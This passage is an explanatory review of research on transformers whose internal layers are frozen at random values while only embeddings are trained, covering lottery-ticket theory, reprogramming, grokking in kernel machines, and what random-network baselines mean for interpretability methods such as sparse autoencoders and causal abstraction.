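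The theory of strong lottery tickets relies on how many different sums a few random numbers can make. Suppose the target weight is 0.37 and the random numbers are 0.62, −0.41, 0.17, −0.08 and 0.91. Keeping only the first three gives a sum of 0.38. Five numbers have 32 subsets, and each additional number doubles that count, so the smallest possible error tends to shrink exponentially as numbers are added.

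Pruning a single random matrix can only keep each entry or set it to zero. With two matrices in a row, many paths through the middle layer connect each input to each output, and their contributions add up, so pruning can choose which paths to keep. In 2020, Malach and colleagues used two random layers for each target layer to prove that wide random networks contain approximations of any fully connected network with half their depth. Pensia and colleagues soon reduced the extra width needed to a logarithmic factor.

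These proofs didn't cover attention. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extended them using pairs of matrices that attention already contains. Apart from a scaling factor, the score between two tokens depends on the query and key matrices only through their product $W_Q W_K^\top$, so the two matrices work like consecutive layers. The value and output matrices form another such pair. Pruning both pairs can therefore approximate any attention layer without adding layers.

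In their theorem, a pruned random attention layer stays within $\epsilon$ of the target at every position, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, if each head's queries and keys have at least

$$n_K = C\,d\,\log\!\left(\frac{8H\alpha^3 d^{3/2}}{\epsilon}\right)$$

coordinates and its values satisfy a similar condition. Here $d$ is the input dimension, $H$ the number of heads, $\alpha$ a bound related to the size of the inputs and $C$ an unspecified constant. Halving the permitted error adds only a fixed number of coordinates, and the length of the input doesn't appear at all. In synthetic experiments, the error fell exponentially as the dimension grew and didn't blow up on longer inputs. The result extends to whole transformers if they have no normalisation.

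The network in the theorem looks very different from an ordinary transformer. With 1,024 input dimensions, 16 heads and an error of 0.01, the logarithm is about 30, so each head would be many times as wide as the input unless $C$ is very small, whereas ordinary heads are much narrower. The random query and key weights are also large, with a standard deviation at $n_K = 1{,}024$ about 160 times the 0.02 that Zhong and Andreas used. Pruning can't enlarge weights that are too small, but an embedding can partly compensate for them with longer vectors, at least without normalisation.

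Otsuka and colleagues prove that random attention networks contain useful subnetworks, the same kind of guarantee that already existed for fully connected and convolutional networks. Their proof treats the attention scores as another product of random matrices, which suggests that such subnetworks are a general feature of wide networks and not specific to transformers.

### Training only scales, shifts or biases

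Frankle, Schwab and Morcos trained even fewer parameters in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (2020). Batch normalisation standardises each feature in an image network, then multiplies it by a scale and adds a shift. With only the scales and shifts trained and every other weight frozen at its random initial value, very deep networks reached 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training the same number of randomly chosen parameters elsewhere in the network gave much lower accuracy. Training moved many of the scales close to zero, which switched off about a third of the random features and partly explains the result.

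This is a softer kind of pruning, and it acts in every layer. It also occurs to some extent in Lu and colleagues' frozen transformers. On CIFAR-10, about a third of their trained parameters were normalisation scales and shifts, so the results don't isolate what the input and output layers can do.

Learned biases can select features too. For example, a strongly negative bias switches a ReLU neuron off. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams et al., 2024) proves that wide feed-forward networks with frozen random weights can, with high probability, approximate any continuous function on a bounded region when training changes only the biases. The paper also gives evidence that bias training works in recurrent networks that predict how a physical system will move.

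Training only the embeddings gives a limited version of this ability. A component shared by all the token embeddings adds the same amount to a neuron's input whatever the token, as a bias would. But a feed-forward layer in Zhong and Andreas's networks has 4,096 neurons, and the shared component has only 1,024 coordinates to adjust them all.

### Reprogramming through the input

The method most similar to embedding-only training is neural reprogramming, which learns a transformation of a network's inputs and leaves its weights unchanged. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein introduced it in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018) as a way to misuse other people's models. They took classifiers trained on ImageNet, surrounded small pictures of handwritten digits with a learned pattern, and assigned ten of the ImageNet labels to the ten digits. The classifiers then recognised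 over 90% of the digits. Later researchers used the technique to adapt existing models to new kinds of data with little computation.

Elsayed and colleagues found that reprogramming worked far less well on classifiers with random weights, and they suspected that the scale of the initial weights might be part of the reason. They used the same learned pattern for every image. Embedding-only training is more flexible because it learns a separate vector for each token and usually trains the output layer too.

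Later theoretical work supports the idea for random transformers. Liu and colleagues present their universality theorem as a guarantee for reprogramming. It holds for every input, whereas earlier guarantees concerned average error under assumptions about the data. Hsu and Lai's theorem covers reprogramming by prompt, and they also cite an experiment by Wang and Lin (2025) in which trained prompts made randomly initialised transformers memorise finite datasets.

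### Modular addition without a neural network

The methods so far mostly solved different tasks from those that random transformers solve. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, tested a much simpler system on modular addition. They used kernel machines, which answer a question by comparing it with all the training questions and giving more weight to the similar ones. In one version, the similarity between questions $x$ and $x'$ is

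$$k(x,x') = (x^\top M x')^2,$$

where the matrix $M$ determines which features of the questions count.

The modulus was 61, so each number became a list of 61 entries with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and each question joined two such lists. The Recursive Feature Machine algorithm alternated between fitting the kernel machine exactly and updating $M$ to emphasise the input directions that most affected the predictions. It used no gradient descent.

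The kernel machine answered all the training questions correctly from the start, but its accuracy on new questions stayed near zero for about eight rounds, then rose sharply to 100%. This delayed generalisation, known as grokking, also occurs in neural networks trained on modular arithmetic.

Between the start and the jump, the blocks of $M$ that link the first number of one question to the second number of another gradually became circulant. Each row of a circulant block repeats the row above, shifted one place to the right, so each entry depends only on the difference between its row and column numbers.

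A short calculation shows why this helps. For the questions $a+b$ and $a'+b'$, the two circulant blocks contribute

$$c_{a'-b} + c_{a-b'}$$

to $x^\top M x'$, where $c$ is the list of numbers in the block's first row and the subscripts wrap round. The two subscripts are equal exactly when $a+b$ and $a'+b'$ have the same answer. Take 3 + 4 and 1 + 1 modulo 5, which both give 2. The subscripts are 1 − 4 and 3 − 1, and both equal 2 after wrapping round.

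Suppose the entries of $c$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $s^2$. The square of the sum then averages $2s^2$ if the subscripts differ and $4s^2$ if they are the same, because in that case the sum is twice a single entry. Questions with the same answer therefore tend to look more alike, whatever the random numbers are.

This fits the most relevant result for random transformers. When Mallinar and colleagues gave standard kernel machines random circulant features, the machines learned modular arithmetic easily without learning any features. Neural networks also learned the task much faster when their inputs were transformed in this way. So random features can be enough if they reflect the way the numbers wrap round.

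The learned features play much the same role as trained embeddings. Each number is encoded as a list with a single 1, so multiplying it by a matrix gives the number its own vector, as an embedding does. The rest of the kernel machine is a fixed nonlinear function and a fitted readout. Every circulant matrix is a combination of the same waves that place numbers on circles. Mallinar and colleagues give theoretical evidence that these features let kernel machines use a Fourier-based algorithm that earlier work proposed for neural networks.

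On modular addition, a squared dot product can replace all of a random transformer's frozen layers if the numbers are represented by suitable vectors. The transformer's perfect score on this task is therefore not evidence that transformers are special.

### What seems to need attention

Recall is a better candidate for a task on which frozen attention matters. Neither the network that only summed its inputs nor MixiT, which has a fixed mixing matrix, could do it. Fully trained LSTMs can, so a network doesn't need attention for recall if its internal weights are trained.

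Frozen recurrent weights are probably a serious handicap for an LSTM because it has to carry each item forward in its memory. At every token, it multiplies the old contents of each memory cell by a forget gate, a number between 0 and 1. With small random weights and no bias, the gates are near one half, so the contents roughly halve at each step. After 20 tokens, only about a millionth remains, but in the recall task the answer can be 60 tokens back.

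Training the embeddings could push some forget gates towards 1, so that those cells keep their contents for longer. But an LSTM layer of width $d$ computes $4d$ gate and update values at each step, while a token's vector has only $d$ coordinates, so the embedding can't set them all independently. The LSTM would also have to store up to 30 pairs and keep them distinct, using dynamics that training couldn't change.

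Attention avoids the storage problem by keeping a vector at every position and comparing the query with all of them. A distant match can score as highly as a near one, and trained embeddings can create the match even though the matrices are frozen. This also helps with decimal addition, because the network can attend to the earlier digits it needs.

This makes a transformer-specific advantage on lookups plausible, but it still has to be tested against an LSTM with frozen recurrent weights and trained embeddings on the same recall task. Zhong and Andreas also leave open whether their findings extend to linear-attention and state-space models, newer families that process long sequences with less computation than standard attention. They would be a useful comparison because many of them summarise the past in a fixed-size memory, as an LSTM does, but have the residual connections and normalisation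 of a transformer.

Those shared components could matter as much as attention does. Teney (2024) found in *Neural Redshift* that networks with random weights strongly favour functions of a certain complexity, and that ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalisation help determine that complexity. Transformers inherit this bias from their components. A fair test of attention would therefore give the frozen recurrent network the same components, as Lu and colleagues partly did.

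## Does the ability lie in the frozen weights or in the embeddings?

The published work supports three different answers. Zhong and Andreas hold that the random network can already perform the task, and that training only finds a way to encode its inputs and outputs. The best argument for this is that when the input contains 150 and 100, the embedding of 150 contains no information about the 100. Only the frozen layers process the two numbers together, so those layers must be able to combine them.

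Liu and colleagues treat the embedding as a program, because a single wide random network can imitate any small attention-only transformer if it gets the right embedding. The random network is then like a computer that plays chess, where we credit the chess program because the same computer could also run a spreadsheet. They suggest that much of a transformer's expressive power may lie in how it represents its input, and less in its learned weights.

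A third answer is that the ability lies in the architecture. Its basic operations, such as comparing vectors by attention, work with almost any weights, so the embeddings only have to adapt to the weights they are given. Random transformers solved the four algorithmic tasks consistently across ten random starts, which supports this view. If addition depended on getting particular weights by luck, some of the networks would have failed at it.

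### Could the embeddings memorise the answers?

If the embeddings had simply stored the answers, there would be no ability to explain. This is most plausible for modular addition, which has only 39,601 questions. Each answer is one of 199 numbers and takes about 7.6 bits to store, so the whole table takes about 302,000 bits and the 95% used for training takes about 287,000.

The number of trained parameters is less clear. Zhong and Andreas list 99,328 parameters in the token embedding for this task. At 1,024 per token, that is enough for only 97 tokens, but addition modulo 199 needs at least 199. The count may come from a version of the task with a smaller modulus, since 97 is also prime. With 199 tokens, the token embedding and the unembedding would have 203,776 parameters each. Adding 5,120 for the positional embedding gives 412,672, about twice the published total.

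Training the input embeddings and the unembedding together is probably enough to memorise the training set, which contains 287,000 bits. With only the input embeddings trained, the network got 68.3% of the training answers right, or about 196,000 bits. With only the unembedding trained, it got 47.9% right, or about 138,000 bits. If training both stored as much as the two did separately, they would have room for about 334,000 bits, more than the training set requires.

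Accuracy on held-out questions can rule out memorisation, which parameter counts can't do. A lookup table has no entry for a question missing from its training data, so it can only guess. The network with trained input embeddings and a frozen unembedding scored 1.2% on the test questions, close to the 0.5% expected from guessing, so it had mostly memorised its training data. Networks with trained token embeddings and a trained unembedding scored 100% on both the training and test questions, so they must have learned a rule that also works on questions they never saw.

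This result doesn't show which part of the network contains the rule. The frozen weights may have computed the sum in both cases, with the random unembedding unable to decode it. The embeddings could also be the program, in which case the network failed because half of that program, the unembedding, was random.

### How much do the embeddings have to learn?

Another way to divide the credit is to estimate how much information about the task the trained vectors must encode. At the start of training, the vectors contain no information about the order of the tokens, such as that token 3 comes after token 2. If the network adds by placing numbers on a circle, training has to find the right arrangement of 199 tokens. Specifying one of the $199!$ possible arrangements takes about 1,240 bits. The unembedding needs a matching arrangement of the answers, which brings the total to about 2,500 bits.

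For the recall task, the network has to learn which query token belongs to which marker, and which output stands for each value. With about 30 markers and 127 values, specifying these pairings takes roughly $\log_2 30! + \log_2 127! \approx 820$ bits. For the bracket task, it has to learn only which token opens, which closes, and which output means "balanced".

| Task | Storing every answer | Learning what the tokens mean | Trained parameters |
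|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 302,000 bits | about 2,500 bits | 412,672 |
| Recall | far too many lists to store | about 820 bits | 626,688 |
| Bracket matching | more than $10^{18}$ bits | a few bits | 90,112 |

Besides meeting this minimum, the embeddings have to fit one particular set of random weights, which probably takes up many of the trained parameters. But fitting the weights requires information about the network, not about addition or brackets.

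In modular addition, the embeddings also place the numbers on a circle, which turns addition into rotation. Much of the arithmetic is therefore in the arrangement of the vectors, which makes the program view persuasive for that task.

Recall depends more on the network itself, because the value that follows b changes from one list to the next while the vector for b stays the same. The embeddings can make a query match its marker, but the network has to compare the query with the current list and copy the value that follows the marker.

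Bracket matching is the task where the embeddings can explain the least of the network's ability. Most of the trained parameters are in 80 positional vectors, which are the same for every string and so can't record where a particular string's brackets open and close. They could help an attention head treat early and late positions differently, or find the end of the string, but they don't have to be trained, since the network also scored 100% with random positional vectors.

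Without them, 8,192 trained parameters remain, and only about half of those matter. One of the four tokens never appears in the input, and the choice between "balanced" and "unbalanced" depends only on the difference between two rows of the unembedding. This leaves three input vectors and one output direction, or 4,096 numbers.

The trained parameters are too few to store a list of balanced strings, but they could store a rule for checking them. In Liu and colleagues' attention-only version of this task, the theorem requires an embedding of exactly 4,096 numbers to specify any target network of the chosen size, which has 3,072 weights.

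### If a random network can imitate everything

Universality creates a problem for the claim that an algorithm is already present in a random network. Adding 647 to the random number 583 digit by digit, ignoring carries, gives 120, and adding a different number could give any other three-digit result. In that sense 583 already contains 120, but it contains every other three-digit number too, so the information that picks out 120 is in the number added.

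The theorem's embedding works in a similar way. Liu and colleagues solve its equations with $E = W R^{\dagger}$, where $W$ comes from the target network's weights and $R^{\dagger}$ from the frozen ones. The embedding contains the target's weights, multiplied by a matrix that cancels the random ones. The same random network can therefore imitate a small transformer that adds, one that subtracts, or one that gives the answers in a scrambled order. Addition is hardly more "already present" in it than the other two tasks are.

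One reply is that the key must be short compared with the message. A three-digit key that turns 583 into a three-digit message proves nothing about 583, but a three-digit key that turned a million random digits into the digits of π would be remarkable. By this standard, the theorem is not evidence that the ability lies in the random weights, because its embeddings can be larger than the networks they describe. The trained embeddings come closer to meeting the standard if they are compared with the full table of answers, but they are still very long compared with a short rule for producing those answers.

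Another reply is that gradient descent must be able to find the embedding, which rules out many tasks. Random transformers couldn't closely imitate even fairly small random networks, and they memorised very little of a table of random pairings. Their success on addition and recall therefore shows that these tasks differ from arbitrary ones.

However, this reply changes the claim. If an algorithm counts as present only when training can easily find an embedding for it, Zhong and Andreas's hypothesis that the procedures exist before training becomes hard to distinguish from their hypothesis that the architecture makes them easy to learn.

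### Changing the weights or the architecture

In the experiments on repeated lookups, the architecture made a larger difference than the weights, although the weights clearly mattered too. For two lookups, adding residual connections and layer normalisation raised a random network's accuracy by about 55 percentage points, and replacing its random weights with Liu and colleagues' hand-built ones added another 14. Without these components, the hand-built weights reached only 33.2%, about three points more than random ones.

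Matching by attention depends partly on the weights. Apart from normalisation, the score between two vectors is $h_i^\top B\,h_j$, where $B$ combines the query and key matrices. For almost any vector $h_j$, a vector that points along $B h_j$ matches it well, so training can create a match even when $B$ is random. But a random $B$ doesn't favour identical vectors. Averaged over random draws of the weights, a vector's score with itself is zero, the same as its score with an unrelated vector.

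Random attention thus compares vectors, and the embeddings determine which ones match. A head in a fully trained network can be more general than a random one, because $B$ can learn to match any vector with itself, which lets the head work for symbols it has never seen.

### Freezing the embeddings instead

The reverse experiment keeps the embeddings fixed and trains the rest of the network. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) did this with logic problems such as "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?" The network had to write out its reasoning, applying the rules repeatedly until it proved the query or could derive nothing new. It had ten layers and used one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. The researchers kept 100 symbols out of the training problems and used them in the test.

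With trainable embeddings, standard networks solved problems with familiar symbols but failed when even one symbol was new. They failed partly because training had made the vectors of the unused symbols almost identical. These symbols are never the right answer, so training lowers their scores in much the same way, while weight decay shrinks the differences between their vectors.

Freezing the embeddings at their random starting values prevented this, because those vectors are nearly perpendicular and easy to tell apart. The networks could then solve problems with unseen symbols, especially if they had extra attention heads for copying and had trained on many different symbols. Replacing all the embeddings with new random ones every 100 steps also worked under suitable conditions. Vectors replaced that often can't accumulate knowledge of logic, so the procedure must be in the other layers.

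In a random transformer, by contrast, only the embedding and unembedding layers are trained, so it may be tied more closely to the symbols it trained on. Zhong and Andreas don't report a test with new symbols, but some theoretical work is relevant. As Lazić and colleagues explain, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2024) studied extremely wide transformers in which only the shared embedding and unembedding matrix was trainable. With varied enough training data, these could handle unseen symbols when the answer was a number. They failed when they had to output an unseen symbol, as copying requires.

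In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) froze the input embeddings of language models with up to 500 million parameters. Each token's vector came from a picture of its written characters, so it reflected the token's shape and length but not its meaning. In the largest models, the training loss curve was almost the same with frozen embeddings as with trainable ones. A smaller model whose vectors came from random black-and-white noise also learned, but five to ten times more slowly.

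Bochkov also reports that a model with frozen embeddings scored 22.29% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 11.37% for the same model with trainable embeddings. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, so this is poor evidence that frozen embeddings improve reasoning. Lazić and colleagues caution that general-purpose models usually benefit from trainable embeddings.

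Bochkov concludes that meaning in language models emerges in the layers above the embeddings and is not a property of the embeddings themselves. His experiment shows that those layers can learn to supply meaning when the embeddings can't, but not that they supply all of it when both can learn. The same caution applies to random transformers, where the embeddings may learn to do what the inner layers would do in ordinary training.

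For language, though, freezing the inner layers did much more harm than freezing the embeddings. Bochkov's models lost little performance with frozen input embeddings, while Zhong and Andreas's story-writing model, with frozen inner layers, had more than three times the perplexity of a fully trained one. The two experiments used different data and model sizes, and Bochkov's models kept far more trainable parameters, but the gap suggests that most of what a language model learns depends on training its inner layers.

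## What does this mean for interpreting circuits in trained models?

Finding a circuit in a trained network doesn't show that training built it. A transformer with frozen random layers can do recall if its embeddings suit those layers, so the induction head in a fully trained model could have developed from something in the initial weights. Some interpretability methods also give much the same results on trained and random networks, so a good result from them is weak evidence that a network has learned anything.

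### Where a trained circuit comes from

Zhong and Andreas leave open whether the mechanisms in their random transformers develop into the circuits of fully trained models, or whether full training forms its circuits differently. Given the same initial weights and examples, the first update to the embeddings is essentially identical whether or not the internal weights are also trained, because the error depends on the embeddings in the same way. The later updates differ because full training has by then changed the internal weights too.

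Full training can quickly move the internal weights away from their random initial values. These weights started with a typical size of about 0.02, and the learning rate was 0.001, so about 20 steps in a consistent direction would change a weight by as much as its initial size. Training on recall lasted 10,000 steps, so full training had ample time to overwrite whatever the random weights could do.

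On recall, the fully trained network's activity after the first layer is much more concentrated in a few directions than the random transformer's. The two networks' mechanisms could still have a common origin, because training could have refined a rough initial mechanism until it was unrecognisable.

In some networks, training has to create structure. Shinnick and colleagues' networks of width 16 failed at recall when they started from random weights, but succeeded when they started with attention layers from a network pretrained on copying, so the random weights lacked something that pretraining supplied. At width 1,024, random transformers succeed, so full training starts with more useful structure. Whether a circuit comes from training or from the random weights may therefore depend on the network's width.

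Grokking doesn't show that training builds the circuit, because a network can take a long time to generalise even when its nonlinear function is fixed from the start. Mallinar and colleagues' kernel machines grokked although only the feature matrix and the fitted readout changed between rounds. The delay was the time it took to find a good encoding for the fixed function. In fully trained transformers, Nanda and colleagues described grokking as the gradual strengthening of a structured mechanism, followed by the removal of memorised answers. That mechanism could have started from a usable pattern in the random weights or from almost nothing.

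*From Condensation to Rank Collapse* finds that query and key weights can change slowly at first, which gives some support to the idea of development. Early in training, such a network resembles Frozen-QK, because useful attention has to come mainly from changes to the vectors that those weights multiply.

Most evidence from language models begins too late in training to settle the matter. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, followed four small models through pretraining on Wikipedia text. They used linear probes, which are simple readouts trained on a network's hidden vectors, to look for information about semantic roles (who did what to whom in a sentence). The probes' scores levelled off within the first 10 to 20 epochs (rounds of training) and changed little afterwards, although the largest model was still improving at epoch 131.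 But the researchers probed only every fifth epoch, and one epoch was about 3,100 steps for the smallest model, so their measurements are too far apart to show how the first useful structure formed.

Griffiths and Musolesi then trained each entire network to answer questions about semantic roles. The early layers stayed similar to their pretrained versions, while the deeper layers changed most. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of vectors have the same geometry, the similarity of the deeper layers fell to between 0.25 and 0.49. So training can keep structure in one part of a network and rewrite it in another. However, these networks were pretrained, and a random one may have less useful structure to keep.

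### Putting the initial weights back

An experiment on the recall task could distinguish the two routes. Researchers would train a network fully, saving checkpoints often from the first few steps onward. At each checkpoint, they would keep the current embeddings and unembedding, reset the internal weights to their initial random values, and measure accuracy.

If accuracy survives this swap early in training and falls only later, the network must have first relied on what the random weights could already do, which training then developed. If the swap reduces accuracy to chance as soon as the network can do the task at all, the network never relied on what the initial weights could do.

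A collapse could also have a trivial cause, because embeddings that fit one set of weights may fail with slightly different ones. The researchers could check this by resuming embedding-only training after the swap and counting the steps until the network recovers. They would compare that count with the steps needed from untrained embeddings and the steps needed when the same trained embeddings are used with a different draw of random weights. If the trained embeddings reduce the number of steps only with the original draw, they have adapted to its particular mechanism, but if they help equally with any draw, they contain more general information, such as which query token belongs to which marker.

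A second measurement could use the position of the induction head. Researchers could find the head that performs the final lookup after embedding-only training, then check whether the same head performs it after full training from the same initial weights. If each layer has 16 heads, this would happen by chance about once in 16 tries. In 20 pairs of networks, six or more matches would occur by chance in about one in a thousand experiments.

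However, even a perfect match would show only that the random initial weights affected where the circuit formed. The heads in a layer initially differ only in these weights, so the weights must influence which head takes on which task, even if training builds the circuit from nothing. Returning the internal weights to their initial values tests whether those values could already do part of the circuit's job.

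### Reading weights without data

Two random transformers can have the same 25 million numbers in their attention and feed-forward matrices but different embeddings, one set trained for recall and the other for brackets. Someone who examined only those matrices could not tell which network did which task. This is the clearest case for Zhong and Andreas's conclusion that inspecting parameter matrices, without a model's behaviour on natural data, may be a fundamentally limited way to understand what the model learned.

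The embeddings are parameters too, however, and including them recovers much of the missing information. In the two-step recall procedure, the final query token has to match the marker's embedding after the first head has moved it. Leaving out normalisation and the other heads, the scores for all pairs of query tokens and markers are proportional to

$$S = E_q\,W_Q^{(2)\top}\,W_K^{(2)}\,W_O^{(1)}W_V^{(1)}\,E_m^{\top},$$

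where the rows of $E_q$ and $E_m$ are the embeddings of the query tokens and markers, and the superscripts number the layers. With about 30 markers, $S$ is a table of about 900 numbers. In a network that uses this procedure, the largest number in each row should belong to the matching marker. A researcher could check this without running the network on a single list.

They would still need the data to know that the task involves markers and values, which tokens are which, and in what order they appear. A large language model has an enormous number of possible tables, and most pairs of tokens may rarely occur together, so a high score in such a table may have no effect on the model's behaviour.

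In 2023, Wen and colleagues published a proof about arbitrary attention patterns in bracket matching, for strings with limited nesting. According to Zhong and Andreas, the proof also covers the weights. In their title, Wen and colleagues call methods that examine one part of a network at a time "myopic". Such methods can mislead. For example, doubling every key and halving every query leaves all the attention scores unchanged, so very different matrices can do the same thing. And if a later layer cancels a head's output, that head can attend to anything without affecting the answer.

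Zhong and Andreas's evidence for this result is indirect, because they show attention patterns for recall but not for brackets. The result is consistent with the fact that random query and key weights were enough for a perfect score on brackets.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, many researchers describe a network's activity with a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a small extra network that rewrites each hidden vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

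$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i\,d_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, the $d_i$ are the dictionary's directions, and all but a few of the coefficients $z_i$ are zero. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and ideally it stands for something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the usual measures of quality can distinguish a trained language model from a random one. It used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The autoencoders had 64 times as many latents as the hidden vector had coordinates, which gives 262,144 latents per layer for the largest model. Only 32 latents could be active at once.

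Autoencoders have too many latents to label by hand, so a language model labels them. For each of 100 sampled latents per autoencoder, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters read the passages where the latent was most active and wrote an explanation. Using only that explanation, it then judged whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. The score is the chance that the model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

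The researchers did this for five versions of each model. None of them is a random transformer with trained embeddings, as the last row of the table shows.

| Version | Token embeddings | Internal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Step 0 | initial random values | initial random values |
| Fully re-randomised | random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
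| Re-randomised inside only | taken from the trained model | random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
| Noise control | new random vector each time a token appears | trained |
| *Random transformer, for comparison* | *trained to fit the frozen layers* | *initial random values* |

In the largest Pythia model, the trained and randomised versions had overlapping scores, while the noise control scored close to chance. The randomised versions did relatively badly in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. On other common measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the hidden vectors, the randomised versions were also generally closer to the trained model than to the noise control.

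The noise control explains much of this. It keeps all the trained internal weights but scores near chance, while the fully re-randomised model keeps none of them and scores about as well as the trained model. A high score seems to require that a word has the same vector each time it appears. Random layers preserve that consistency, so an autoencoder can find a latent for a particular word even in an untrained network. For example, one latent in the middle of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to "trainers" whether the word meant shoes or people who train others.

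Heap and colleagues found a simple measure that does separate the networks. It is the entropy of a latent's activity across different tokens,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $t$. A latent that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers respond to more abstract properties of the text. In the random models, it tended to stay low.

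High entropy alone isn't enough, because latents in the noise control also responded to many tokens, but with no pattern that an explanation could capture. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and had explanations that predicted their activity well. Averaging explanation scores over all latents hides this group.

It is less clear why random networks contain such neat latents. The structure may come from the text. If the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ has only a few active entries, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$, which depends on the same few entries through a different dictionary. Alternatively, random layers may create apparent sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed unstructured random vectors through a small random network, its outputs looked almost as sparse as those for structured inputs. They found some support for both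 explanations but did not determine which matters more.

Some measures do separate trained from random models. According to Heap and colleagues, explanation scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers in a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random ones. Work on such baselines continues, and the question in the subtitle of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is whether sparse autoencoders beat random ones.

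Zhong and Andreas suggested a further test, which is to try feature dictionaries and automatic neuron labelling on random transformers that can do a task. In the recall task, a useful autoencoder should find a latent for "the marker before this value was b", which no single token determines. Finding it would be a success, even though the internal weights are random.

### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained network

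A sparse autoencoder only describes a network's activity. Causal abstraction also changes that activity and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem of random networks affects this method too.

The text in one of their tasks introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, then says that Kristi gave something to someone, but stops just before the recipient's name. The next word should be "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The answer is the name in the other position.

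To test whether a network uses this variable, researchers run the network on the sentence above and on another in which the first-named person is the giver. They copy the part of the hidden vector that supposedly holds the variable from the second run into the first. If the algorithm describes the network, the network's answer should switch from Juana to Kristi. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

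The variable may not sit in particular coordinates of the hidden vector, so the method first learns an alignment map $\varphi$ that rearranges the vector into new coordinates. It swaps some of those and then reverses the map:

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\operatorname{swap}(\varphi(h_{\text{base}}),\,\varphi(h_{\text{source}}))\big).$$

Gradient descent trains $\varphi$ to make the swaps succeed. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction permits any reversible map.

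Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, under mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The proof relies mainly on two of these assumptions. The first is that no two inputs produce the same hidden vector, so a complicated enough map can identify the input from the vector. The second is that every possible output has a hidden vector that produces it, so the map can always select one that leads to the predicted answer. Together, these allow the map to carry out the algorithm itself.

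The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover untrained networks, for which the evidence is experimental. On a task with two possible answers, a nonlinear map reached over 80% intervention accuracy on a small random network. On the sentences about names, accuracy was nearly perfect for randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, although none of these models could do the task.

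An eight-layer nonlinear map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of the 410-million-parameter model's training, including before it began. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. The model itself began to succeed at the task around step 3,000. Plausibly, the hidden vectors always contained enough information to work out the answer, and training made it available in a simple form. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also have learned part of the task.

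Testing a map on new data can reveal that it has learned too much. The map's accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from its training data. If it had found a real variable for the order of the names, it should have worked with new names too, provided the network handled them.

Like trained embeddings, an alignment map is adjusted to fit a fixed network until the network gives the right answers. But the map can do far more of the task itself, because it acts on a hidden vector that already contains information about the whole sentence, whereas an embedding converts each token without any information about the others. The result for untrained Pythia models is therefore much weaker evidence of an algorithm in the network than a random transformer's success at recall.

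### Choosing the right control

These results make random networks useful as controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating every explanation as a statistical hypothesis. Its title refers to a brain-scanning demonstration in which an analysis without the proper correction showed apparent activity in a dead salmon.

Researchers start with a set of null models, which keep the network's architecture but disrupt the computation being explained. They apply the same interpretability method to each null model and compare its score with the real network's. If none of 99 null models scores as high as the real network, the usual estimate of the probability of getting such a score by chance is at most one in a hundred.

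The meaning of the comparison depends on the null model. The paper's suggestions include randomising all the weights, reinitialising one block of the network, using partly trained checkpoints and shuffling the labels. A random transformer with trained embeddings would be a different kind of control, because it may be able to do the task.

| Control | Can it do the task? | What a clear difference from the trained network would show |
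|---|---|---|
| Untouched random network | no | the result depends on training of some kind |
| Random layers with the trained model's own embeddings | usually no | the result depends on the trained layers or how they fit the embeddings |
| Random transformer with embeddings trained on the task | sometimes | the result depends on training the internal layers |
| Network trained on shuffled labels | only answers it memorised | the result depends on the real relation between questions and answers |

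If a method finds an addition algorithm in an untouched random network, the finding is wrong because that network can't add, but the same finding may well be right for a random transformer that adds perfectly. Zhong and Andreas's result therefore rules out inferring from a working circuit that training shaped the internal weights, but it doesn't make circuit analysis unreliable in general.

The random transformer and the fully trained network both score 100% on recall at width 1,024. This makes them particularly good to compare, because any difference in what an interpretability method finds can't be due to one network being better at the task.

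The size of a control's random weights also matters. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, networks re-randomised to match the sizes of the trained weights were more similar to the trained model than the network at its original initialisation. A control with much smaller weights could differ from a trained network for reasons unrelated to what the trained network learned.

### Subtracting a random score

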